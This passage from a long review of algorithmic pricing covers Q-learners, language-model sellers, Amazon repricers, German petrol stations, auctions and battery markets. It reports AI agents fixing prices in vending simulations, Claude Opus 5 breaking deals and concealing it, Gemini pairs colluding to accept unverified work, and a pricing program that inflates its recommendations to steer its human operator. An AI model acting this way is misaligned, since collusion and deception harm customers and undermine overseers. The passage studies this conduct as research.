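| One seller is a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.583 | 8% |
| One seller is a Q-learner with a fixed strategy | 1.506 | 2% |

The pairs with a Q-learner never settled within 1,000 periods, so their figures are averages of the lower of the two final prices. The language-model agent repeatedly tried to hold its price steady, but the Q-learner's price kept jumping, and the agent lowered its own in response.

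A short-sighted seller has no incentive to avoid later punishment. In one typical run, one such seller charged about 1.60 and its patient rival about 1.65. By the demand formula, the short-sighted seller earned about 0.30 per period and the patient one about 0.26.

To explain the effect of hidden prices, Keppo and colleagues use a model in which a seller notices its rival's price cut with probability ρ and then charges the Nash price forever. If a cut gains G once and the punishment costs L in every later period, the threat works when

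$$\delta\ge\frac{G}{G+\rho L}$$

At the monopoly price in the test market, G is about 0.074 and L is 0.115. The discount factor must then be at least 0.39 if the rival notices every cut, 0.56 if it notices half of them and 0.87 if it notices a tenth. This effect is in the right direction but can't explain the experiment, because the agents' prompts set the discount factor at 0.95. At that value, the threat deters cuts as long as the rival notices at least one in 30. Demand in this market isn't random, so a seller could detect every cut from the drop in its own sales. But in a typical run, the agent with less information kept its price at 1.60 while its rival tested lower prices and settled at 1.55.

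Differences between sellers helped customers less when Keppo and colleagues repeated the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per pairing. Two identical patient agents charged 2.312 on average. The price fell to 1.999 when one agent was short-sighted and to 2.087 when one couldn't see its rival's prices. All three prices are above the monopoly price of 1.925, which is the most profitable for the sellers, so making the agents different moved the price closer to it. If both sellers charged 2.312, their profit gain would be only 0.14, because so many customers would buy nothing. If both charged 1.999, it would be 0.96.

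Keppo and colleagues also compare every price with 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers, which makes their larger markets look more competitive than they were. By the demand formula, the Nash price is about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. The average price rose from 1.801 to 2.000 when a third seller joined, then fell to 1.632 with four sellers and 1.514 with five. With three, four and five sellers, the agents therefore charged 46%, 23% and 15% above the Nash price, instead of the reported 36%, 11% and 3%, so even five agents were not close to competing fully.

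### Markets that mix four models

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied markets with four sellers, each run by one of four models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. These were the providers' cheapest models, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Each agent was prompted to maximise long-run profit and could see the last 20 periods and its own short notes. Demand follows the same formula as in the test market, but with four sellers the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

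Lee tested eleven mixes, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. The results below cover the last 50 periods of each run. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
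| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Mixing models made no clear difference overall. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Lee cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who similarly found about as much collusion between models from different providers as between copies of the same model.

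Individual mixes did differ, mainly because the models started at different prices. Gemini opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50 in every run. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models rarely changed them. A market with two Gemini sellers therefore started at a higher price and tended to settle at a higher one. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers settled at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half of the Nash profit. With 20 runs per mix, most effects of particular combinations are uncertain. The clearest drop was in the market with one seller of each model, where half the runs ended near the Nash price.

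The GPT sellers brought back the moving-target problem, because they kept shifting their prices towards their rivals' and the rivals responded to each shift. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them. In the all-GPT market, sellers earned less than the Nash profit because their prices had drifted far above the monopoly level, so a low profit gain doesn't always mean competition.

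### Why one seller holds prices up and another profits

When two Gemini sellers shared a market with two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. At those prices, the demand formula implies a profit per period of 0.167 for each Gemini seller and 0.197 for each DeepSeek seller. Gemini's higher price protects the profits of all four sellers, but the DeepSeek sellers win more customers by charging slightly less. DeepSeek earned more than Gemini in 14 of the 20 runs, the same in five and less in one.

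This gap lasts only if the more expensive seller tolerates it. Once prices had settled, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time. One Gemini seller could have raised its profit to 0.187 by matching the lower price of 1.79, as long as nobody reacted. If matching started a price war, it could end up with the Nash profit of 0.0815, less than half of what it earned by holding its price. Lee doesn't test how rivals would have reacted, so we can't tell whether holding the price was a mistake.

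Economists call this pattern price leadership. One firm sets a high price and loses some sales to the firms that follow it. In Lee's six markets with two models each, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the market with one seller of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. Lee warns that an authority looking for the firm that raised prices may find the one that gained least.

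Q-learners also reached lopsided outcomes, such as Klein's cycles, where one seller always restored the high price and the other waited for it. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained 250 pairs at each cost level, and between 20 and 52 of each 250 ended with constant but different prices. Those learners all used the same program, so chance during training decided which seller got the better role, and their tables then preserved it. In Lee's markets, the role depended largely on the model, so a firm could influence it through its choice of vendor. The interface can matter too, since Bichler and colleagues saw a similar division between two agents that used the same model but received different information.

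A leader that starts out less profitable than its follower can later earn more. In one of Keppo and colleagues' runs with a large and a small model, the larger model first kept its price steady while the smaller one learned to follow. The larger model then cut its price to 1.75 while the smaller one charged 1.80. By the demand formula, the larger model earned 0.343 per period at these prices and the smaller one 0.300.

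### What messages change

An independent learner gets information about its rival only from the prices and profits it observes. A seller that can send messages can also influence its rival without changing its own price, and can describe plans that past prices don't reveal. It might announce that it will charge 1.90 from Monday, or disclose its costs. If the rival's price then depends on those costs, the rival is no longer uncoupled in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense. A Q-table would also need a separate row for every possible message, so results for tabular learners don't extend to agents that exchange emails.

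Messages can help with a problem that held back many of den Boer and colleagues' Q-learners, which had to switch to the high price at nearly the same time. Two agents that can write to each other can simply name a price and a date. They can also choose among the many prices that patient sellers could sustain. Messages also matter legally because, as Lee notes, antitrust law generally requires an agreement.

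A promise doesn't change the profit from undercutting, however, so sellers still need a reason to keep it. Being able to talk doesn't guarantee high prices either. In another of Cahyono's pilots, five GPT-6-Luna sellers could chat with each other, and a simulated chief executive pressed them to raise their margins. They all asked the same price in every hour of trading. But after 20 hours, four of the five sessions were trading at $86.68 to $90.50, close to the competitive price of $90, and only one was above $92.

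Once agents have made a deal, deleting their messages may not undo it. In Cahyono's joint task, five of the 15 Gemini pairs started accepting unverified work after explicitly agreeing to do so. After Cahyono stopped the reward and deleted their messages, both agents in these pairs still accepted unverified work in 22 of 23 episodes. Gemini pairs without an explicit agreement did so in only 11 of 50. Cahyono suggests that the agents had restated their agreement elsewhere in their records, such as in the reasons they gave for their verdicts.

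### Price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, runs simulations in which language models manage vending machines. In the standard version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, one agent handles stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email each other.

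Price agreements have come up repeatedly in these tests, more often with some models than others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in the Arena, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models. When Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

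In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Andon Labs also found that Fable 5 sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did. This could explain part of the difference, but the share of emails about coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5.

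In July 2026, Andon Labs ran a simulated vending competition between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The agents emailed each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices when they learned that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In TechCrunch's account, quoted by Reece (2026), all three agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol lowered its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller.

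Opus 5 broke the most agreements, with 11 against two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed's summary of TechCrunch's report. Opus 5 dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. A few days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 behaved deceptively less often than its other recent models, but that result came from the company's own audits, where the model didn't face the same competition.

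These accounts show that agents make and break price agreements, but not how much customers overpaid. Measuring that would require a competitive benchmark for the simulated street, like the Nash price in the test market. One round with three models also can't show how often each model would behave this way.

The instructions probably encouraged the broken promises. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that each agent was told to make more money than the other models, rather than to maximise its own profit. In the test market, a seller that undercuts a price of 1.925 by charging 1.473 gains only 0.030 in profit but moves 0.250 ahead of its rival. If the rival then matches the cut, the first seller loses its lead but is no further behind than before. Ordinary retaliation therefore can't deter a seller that cares only about its lead. The agents could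 write to a simulated management, but they received only an automatic reply that their report might or might not be acted on.

Agents can behave very differently when their instructions cover more than money. Keppo and colleagues told pairs of patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without saying how. In five runs, their average price fell from 2.312 to 1.044, barely above the unit cost of 1. If both sellers charge 1.044, each earns about 0.022, a tenth of the Nash profit. A firm would therefore have a strong reason to leave that instruction out.

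## What markets with automated pricing show

Researchers studying a real market usually see only the prices, whereas in a simulation they can freeze a learner's strategy or force it to cut its price. *Pricing Algorithms Out of the Box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2025) classifies the repricing products that sellers can buy, which range from fixed rules to self-learning AI. Price records can show whether prices rose, fell or cycled after sellers adopted such products. They are much weaker evidence that a program learned to produce the change, because a fixed rule or a manager can produce similar prices.

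### A $23.7 million book

In 2011, Amazon listed 17 copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. The biologist Michael Eisen followed the two new copies' prices and worked out both sellers' rules, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

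Each daily round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. If the two multipliers are a and b, the price after n rounds is

$$B_n=(ab)^n\,B_0$$

Prices rise without limit if ab is greater than 1, stay constant if it equals 1, and fall towards zero if it is less than 1. Because profnath undercut its rival by only 0.17%, any markup by the rival above about 0.17% would have made prices rise without limit.

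The recorded prices fit this formula closely. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook charge $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds of the formula raise that price to the peak of $23,698,655.93, which it reached on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97, again about 1.27 times as much. Under the same rules, the price would have taken about 51 days to return to its peak.

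Neither rule involved learning, exploration or any estimate of demand. As with the two shops that chose sale days, the instability came from how each seller reacted to the other. Each round of repricing multiplied the prices by a constant factor above 1, so they kept rising. Each rule could make sense by itself. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a markup. A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the increases.

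### Amazon sellers that reset their prices

Most repricing rules undercut rivals, which pushes prices down. Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* estimates that firms lower their prices by 16.93% when they start using repricing tools, and that market prices fall by 9.67%. Repricing companies responded by offering "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow.

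These programs follow rules, and the seller typically chooses how far to undercut and sets a minimum and a maximum price. A resetting program undercuts until it would reach the minimum, then raises its price to the maximum. Sellers with daily cycles mostly reset their prices around 4 a.m., when few customers are buying and a high price loses them few sales.

A small example shows why a seller might want this. Suppose a product costs nothing to supply and 20 − p customers buy it at price p, so the monopoly price is 10 and the monopoly profit is 100. Two sellers take turns setting prices, and the cheaper one serves everyone. Each undercuts the other by 1, except that one raises its price to 16 whenever its next cut would take it to 4. The lower of the two prices then falls from 15 to 5, stays there for one more period while that seller resets, and returns to 15.

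Over the whole cycle, that price averages 9.6 and the sellers together earn 89% of the monopoly profit. As in Klein's simulated cycles, the seller that restores the high price earns less than its rival, about 38 per period compared with about 50. Without the resets, however, the sellers would undercut each other until both earned nothing.

In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, Musolff finds that competitors' prices and market prices eventually rise by 11.4% after a seller adopts a resetting strategy. If this increase followed the 9.67% fall in the same market, the price would end up about 0.6% above where it began. This comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of markets. Resets were still relatively rare, even though every product in the sample had at least one seller with a repricing tool.

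The cycles resemble those of Maskin and Tirole, but Musolff finds a better fit with a model in which sellers choose a rule and its settings, then leave the pricing to the program. Maskin and Tirole's sellers decide at random whether to wait for a rival to raise the price, which the available settings don't allow. Musolff's model implies that the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price, and that cycling could become much more common if the available tools stayed the same.

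People do most of the adapting in this market. Vendors designed resets after undercutting had become costly, and merchants decide whether to switch them on. A researcher who saw only the rising prices might conclude that the software had learned something its designers had worked out.

Automation can also affect prices through advertising. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies Q-learners that choose both prices and advertising bids, and predicts that this can lead to lower prices when customers' search costs are high. Consistent with this, greater algorithm use in its Amazon data is associated with lower prices in markets with high search costs, relative to markets with low search costs. The data measure algorithm use with an index, which doesn't show whether the sellers' programs learned or followed rules.

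### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

A fast program can raise prices just by being predictable. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives the example of a retailer whose program always undercuts a rival by $3. The rival can't become the cheaper seller by lowering its price, so it has less reason to lower it.

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2021), Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early on Sunday mornings. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

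Speed alone can produce such a gap in the test market. Suppose one seller can reply almost at once to any price and always chooses its most profitable reply. The slow seller knows this, so it chooses the price that will earn it the most after the reply. Under the demand formula, that price is about 1.64, and the fast seller replies with about 1.55. The slow seller earns 0.237 and the fast one 0.295, compared with 0.223 each at the Nash price. The profit gain is 0.38, even though neither seller learns or punishes the other.

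Brown and MacKay's model predicts that sellers will settle on different pricing speeds, because each earns more when their speeds differ than when they match. Both gain from the higher prices, but the faster seller gains more. Kephart and colleagues had expected an arms race in speed.

Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the retailers' average prices and market shares, then calculated what would happen if all five set prices simultaneously. In the model, the differences in pricing technology raise average prices by 5.2% and profits by 9.6%, and lower consumer surplus by 4.1%. These figures depend on the model being right, since nobody observed the same retailers without their algorithms. The observed price gaps may also partly reflect other differences between the retailers, such as customer loyalty.

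The fast retailers reacted quickly when slower ones changed their prices, which suggests they used automated rules that track rivals. Brown and MacKay didn't see the software, so it is unknown whether any of it also learned, but their explanation works whether or not it did. In the published version, Brown and MacKay (2023) add that simple pricing algorithms can worsen the price effects of mergers.

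### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence for learned collusion comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations. Since 2013, these stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. The reports let researchers track prices at each station and let pricing software track local rivals just as closely.

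The researchers couldn't see which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023) describe the version of the study that the *Journal of Political Economy* accepted. It tracks four markers for each station: how often it changes its price each day, how fast it responds to competitors, how strongly it reacts to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacts to local weather. For each marker, the researchers used a statistical test to find the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition, mostly in the summer of 2017. Vendors' promotional material suggests that the software became widely available around then.

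Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, since better-managed stations might be more likely to adopt and also earn more. The study therefore uses the share of a brand's stations that adopted as a stand-in for support from headquarters, which makes a station more likely to adopt for reasons that have little to do with its own manager or neighbourhood. This approach would fail if headquarters changed its pricing policy in some other way at the same time.

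With this method, adoption raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher when all of them had adopted than when none had. The estimates changed between versions of the study:

| Version | Rise in adopters' margins | Rise where all local rivals adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Assad and colleagues, July 2020 | 12% | Nearly 30% |
| Assad, August 2020 | 9% | 28% |
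| Assad and colleagues, January 2021 | 9% | 38% |
| Clark and Ershov, 2023 | About 15% | Almost 40% |

The drafts' figures in the last column are for markets with exactly two stations. A 2024 webinar summary from the Marketing Science Institute gives 30% for markets with two or three stations. The increase is large in every version, but its exact size depends on how the researchers define adoption and markets.

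In the 2021 draft, margins in two-station markets rose by 3.2 cents a litre when both stations adopted the software, but didn't change when only one did. Stations without a local competitor also saw no statistically significant change. If the software raised margins mainly by predicting demand or wholesale costs better, lone adopters and stations without local competitors should have gained too. The increase therefore seems to come from how automated rivals respond to each other.

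### Whether the petrol software learned to collude

In the 2020 and 2021 drafts of their paper, Assad and colleagues found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. They interpret the delay as a sign that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other, as Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners did.

The resemblance is loose. Even at 20 price changes a day, a station would set only about 7,300 prices in a year. At that rate, Calvano and colleagues' learners would typically need more than a century to settle, and Frick's neural networks would need almost seven years of training. A petrol program could learn faster by generalising and by training on old sales data before it set any prices, so learning could still explain the delay. But station owners might also have taken a year to trust the software with higher prices, or vendors might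 have revised it in the meantime.

After both stations in a market had adopted automated pricing, each was more likely to respond to the other's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, while its response to price rises didn't change. This looks like punishment, but a fixed rule that matches every cut would produce the same pattern. Response speed is also one of the markers used to identify adopters, so their faster responses are partly a result of the method, although the difference between cuts and rises is not.

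Brown and MacKay suggest another explanation for the finding that only joint adoption matters. If both stations commit to quick automatic replies, prices can rise without any learned threats. But that rise would normally come soon after both had adopted, so the year's delay is evidence against this explanation.

The 2020 draft discusses a program from the Danish company a2i Systems, whose website said it was based on "learning algorithms". The program trains on past sales, competitors' prices and conditions such as the weather, then updates as new sales come in. The researchers don't know its exact design or which stations used it, and other vendors sold similar products. If rivals bought the same program, it might also have coordinated their prices through shared data. The evidence that joint adoption raised margins is fairly strong, but for these reasons we don't know whether the stations'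 software learned to collude.

The size of the increase doesn't settle the matter either, because people can achieve a similar increase. In Melbourne, the largest petrol retailers coordinated prices through a private data-sharing platform and raised market margins by about 30% over seven years, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. In a 2020 version of the simulation study described earlier, Klein noted that all known collusion cases involving algorithms had also involved some illegal human behaviour. In two of these cases, from 2015 and 2016, online poster sellers used algorithms to carry out price agreements.

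Average margins also don't show how much prices move, and steadier prices aren't necessarily lower. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (2026) reports that German petrol prices went from one cycle a day to seven or eight, with more than 20 price changes a day at each station. In 2026, Germany limited stations to one price rise a day, at noon. The Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE) estimates that petrol margins have since increased by about six cents a litre on average. One possible reason is that price cuts are riskier when a station must wait until noon to reverse them. The estimate is uncertain because it covers a short period that overlaps with fuel price increases during the Iran conflict.

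### People who approve or override prices

Simulated learners charge whatever price they choose, but in a firm someone may change the algorithm's price before customers see it. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) note in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* that many companies add human oversight to their pricing algorithms. But Clark and Ershov report that, according to developers of petrol-pricing software, a large majority of adopters let it run without human intervention.

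*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment on how people use a self-learning pricing algorithm that can collude. In the baseline, participants set prices themselves. In a second version, they could hand pricing over to the algorithm at the start of each repeated game, and in a third, they received its recommendations and could override them. They relied on the algorithm more when they could override it. Prices were lower than in the baseline in both versions with the algorithm, so competition increased even though the algorithm was capable of collusion.

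One likely reason is that a collusive strategy depends on what the rival does. Eschenbaum and colleagues' trained Q-learners lost most of their extra profit when they met unfamiliar rivals. A person who sometimes takes over from the software is also an unfamiliar rival. But laboratory participants may behave differently from managers who work with the same software for years.

Hotels often use recommendations instead of full automation. Den Boer and colleagues cite *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2026), which studies how people respond to them. Recommendations create a second moving-target problem, between the program and its user. Suppose a manager thinks that price changes of less than 5% aren't worth the trouble. A room costs €100, and the program estimates that €103 would be best. If it recommends €103, the price stays at €100, and the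 program gets no data on demand at €103. If it recommends €105, the manager accepts, and the price ends up €2 away from the program's estimate instead of €3.

A program that learns from the resulting profits could therefore start exaggerating its recommendations. The manager might then give them less weight, and the program would have to adjust again. An outsider who saw only the room prices might attribute the price changes to guests or competing hotels.

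The language-model agents that vendors have designed to wait for an operator's approval work in a similar way. According to Bichler and colleagues, these agents connect to a merchant's catalogue, inventory, pricing and advertising systems. Waiting for approval also slows the agents down. If an operator approved one price a day, Fish and colleagues' experiment would take about ten months.

Human approval is better at catching obvious pricing errors than moderate overpricing. A person who had to confirm each new price of *The Making of a Fly* would have noticed the mistake long before the price reached a million dollars. A price 10% above the competitive level is much harder to spot because it is profitable and close to what the rival charges, and the operator has no Nash price to compare it with. An operator whose job is to protect profits also has little reason to reject it.

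### Language models and live prices

Very little public evidence exists on language models that set live prices. The language-model results described so far come from simulations, and the field studies above concern other kinds of software. The German petrol data, for example, end in December 2018. Bichler and colleagues cite proposals for language-model pricing in online retail as well as the vendors' designs. These describe how an agent could work, but not how many sellers use one, how often operators change its prices, or what customers pay.

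The petrol study's method may not work well for language-model agents. It detected adoption by looking for stations that began to change their prices more often and respond faster. A merchant that replaces an ordinary repricing program with a language-model agent might reprice less often, especially if a person approves each change, so the switch might not show these signs. If prices then rose, researchers couldn't distinguish the agent's choices from its operator's using the price record alone.

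Researchers would need the merchant's own logs, including the agent's instructions, the market record it read, the price it proposed and the price the operator approved. The dates of model updates would be particularly useful, because when a provider changes a model, many merchants' agents change on the same day, regardless of local market conditions. Researchers could then compare prices just before and after the update, much as the petrol study used headquarters' decisions to separate the software's effect from local conditions.

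## Agents that share resources instead of setting prices

Software also picks routes through networks, bids for advertising space and decides when to charge batteries. These programs face the same moving-target problem as sellers, but different people may gain when they miss the equilibrium. Sellers that keep their prices above the Nash price gain at their customers' expense, while drivers on a road network may all get home sooner if they stay away from its equilibrium.

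### A shortcut that slows everyone down

Suppose 100 drivers travel between two towns every day. There are two narrow roads, and each takes as many hours as the share of drivers on it, so half the drivers on a narrow road means a half-hour trip. Two wide roads always take an hour. The northern route combines one narrow road with one wide road, and the southern route does the same with the other two. A shortcut connects the narrow roads, so drivers who use it avoid both wide ones. If everyone else splits evenly between north and south, the trips take this long, in hours:

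| Drivers on the shortcut | Trip by the shortcut | Trip by either main route | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 50 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 2.00 | – | 2.00 |

The shortcut is never slower than the main routes, whatever the other drivers do, so in the Nash equilibrium all 100 drivers take it. They spend two hours on the road, half an hour more than if the shortcut didn't exist. This is the Braess paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. The drivers' choice of route is an example of a congestion game, where a route gets slower as more players choose it.

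In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax put 100 Q-learners on this network for 100,000 rounds. Each learner keeps one estimate per route, considers only the current trip, and picks a route at random 1% of the time throughout. Congestion games are potential games, in which some other kinds of learner are sure to settle, but these Q-learners didn't. When they learned only from the route they had just taken, travel times rose slowly towards two hours, dropped sharply, and began to rise again.

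Outdated estimates produce the cycle. Suppose a driver last took the northern route when half the drivers were on the shortcut, so its estimate for that route is 1.75 hours. It estimates 1.5 hours for the shortcut, but everyone now takes the shortcut and the trip lasts two hours. With a learning rate of 0.6, one slow trip raises the driver's estimate for the shortcut to 1.8 hours, and it returns to the northern route. If many drivers do this at around the same time, traffic speeds up everywhere. Drivers that try the shortcut at random then find it fast again, and the others drift back to it. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same driver would need 69 slow trips before it switched.

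The equilibrium trip takes two hours, the longest this network can produce, so any cycle that takes drivers away from the equilibrium shortens their trips on average. Average trips were shortest at learning rates of about 0.6 to 0.8, while slow learners' trips stayed close to two hours for long stretches. Feedback about the other routes made trips longer. When drivers updated their estimates for all three routes at the same speed, the cycles disappeared and trips returned to roughly the equilibrium length.

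Yet each driver gains by using that feedback, unlike Asker and colleagues' sellers, who would lose by switching to it. One driver among 100 barely affects traffic, so it can benefit from better information without ending the cycle that helps it.

The choice of learning rate creates a similar conflict. If everyone else uses a rate of 0.6, a driver does best with about 0.01, which averages out the noise from the fast learners. If everyone else learns slowly, a fast learner does better. Carissimo and colleagues therefore expect self-interested designers to choose a mixture of settings that improves little on the equilibrium, although the study tested only what a single driver gains by deviating. In Conjeaud's model, by contrast, two owners choose exploration rates and always earn more than the Nash profit, both in pricing and in first-price auctions. The number of players may explain the difference,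 since a learner with only one opponent detects when that opponent exploits it.

### Who pays when learners miss the equilibrium

On the road network, the drivers are the only people affected. If their average trip falls from 2 hours to 1.63, they save 37 hours a day between them and nobody loses any.

In the test market, sellers' gains come from buyers, who lose more than the sellers gain. When both prices rise from the Nash level to the monopoly level, the two sellers together earn 0.229 more per period. By the demand formula, buyers lose 0.388, because some pay more and others stop buying. A regulator who wanted to help the public would therefore encourage the failure to reach equilibrium on roads, where it can be a benefit, and prevent it in shops, where it can do harm.

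### Q-learners that bid in auctions

Online advertising auctions run many thousands of times a day, so software usually does the bidding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two Q-learners that repeatedly bid for an item worth 1 to each of them. They could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and had no memory of earlier auctions. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the loser's bid in a second-price auction. In both formats, the one-period Nash equilibrium is for both learners to bid 0.95.

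After a million auctions, the second-price bidders had reached that equilibrium in every run that converged. The first-price bidders paid 0.24 on average, and each earned about 0.38 per auction instead of 0.025. That is a profit gain of 0.79, where 1 is the gain if both bid 0.05. One of them always wins an item that both value equally, so the bidders gain exactly what the auctioneer loses.

The formats differ in what happens after one bidder tries a higher bid. Suppose both bid 0.30 and earn 0.35 on average. One then tries 0.35 and wins every time, while the other earns nothing and starts trying other bids. In a first-price auction, the winner earns 0.65 and does best by bidding only slightly more than its rival, so the two are likely to tie again at a low bid such as 0.35. There they earn 0.325 each, which is less than their stored estimate for 0.30, and they drift back down. In a second-price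 auction, the winner pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95. It gains nothing by keeping its bid low, so the next tie tends to be higher.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against others. Second-price bidders that started at 0.40 still rose to the equilibrium, so failure to discover low bids wasn't the problem. When they made exploration favour lower bids, low bids became common in second-price auctions too. The result also didn't depend on exploration ending. With a constant exploration rate of 0.1% over 100 million auctions, first-price bidders never settled, but they spent most of their time moving among low bids.

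The low bids disappeared when the auctioneer revealed the winning bid, which gave the learners full feedback. A bidder whose rival has moved to 0.35 can calculate that 0.30 would have lost, and it no longer drifts back. Google began to tell buyers the lowest bid that would have won when it switched its display advertising auctions to first-price in 2019. Fuller feedback moves learners towards the equilibrium in both the learners' auction and the road network, but this raises the auctioneer's revenue in the auction and lengthens everybody's trip on the roads.

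The low bids depend heavily on the learning algorithm and its settings. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced them but found that the effect wasn't robust to other Q-learning settings and vanished when a Q-learner faced a different standard algorithm such as Exp3. They also showed that first-price auctions can bring in less revenue than second-price auctions even in equilibrium, if bidders maximise their return on each dollar spent instead of their profit. So a fall in revenue after a switch to first-price auctions is weak evidence of collusion.

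Rawat (*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, 2023) varied many features of the auction and the bidders at once. For Q-learners with constant values, the auction format made almost no difference to revenue, while changing the number of bidders shifted revenue by about 11% of its average. Many real advertisers use pacing software, which spreads a fixed budget over many auctions. With pacing, first-price auctions raised more revenue than second-price ones. An auctioneer that relied on the Q-learning results could therefore choose the wrong format.

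### Batteries that buy and sell electricity

A battery operator buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive, which narrows the gap between the two prices. Suppose the night price is €20 plus €1 for every unit that batteries buy, and the evening price is €80 minus €1 for every unit they sell. In the one-day Nash equilibrium, two fleets each store 10 units, the prices are €40 and €60, and each fleet earns €200. If both hold back and store only 7.5 units each, the prices are €35 and €65, so each fleet earns €225 and evening customers pay €5 more per unit.

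Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied independent learners that trade a storable good in this way. The learners see past market prices and their own profits, but not their rivals' actions. They quickly reached seemingly collusive decisions, which Abada and Lambin attribute to imperfect exploration. A battery also makes learning harder than it is for a seller, because energy sold now isn't available later.

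*Algorithms in Power Markets*, an earlier summary of the work, describes learners that each run a fleet of batteries for many households and try to maximise those households' surplus. Abada and Lambin added a public operator that aimed to benefit everyone, but it barely restrained the others. Having a public participant intervene while the algorithms were still learning worked better, as did giving each small battery owner a separate algorithm. In the example above, ten independent fleets at their Nash equilibrium would reduce the price gap from €20 to about €5.50, because no single fleet could gain much by holding back.

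Staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) consider their electricity market vulnerable to algorithmic collusion. Generators there compete every five minutes, and the ten largest companies produced nearly 80% of the electricity in 2023. In *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, the staff recommend against publishing data that could reveal how much a competitor can store or generate. The auction results, where more information increased competition, may not apply here because those bidders had no memory. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders that remember past bids could use the same information to coordinate. The AEMC staff assess a risk and don't report a case of learned collusion in their market.

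### Language-model agents that make the same choice
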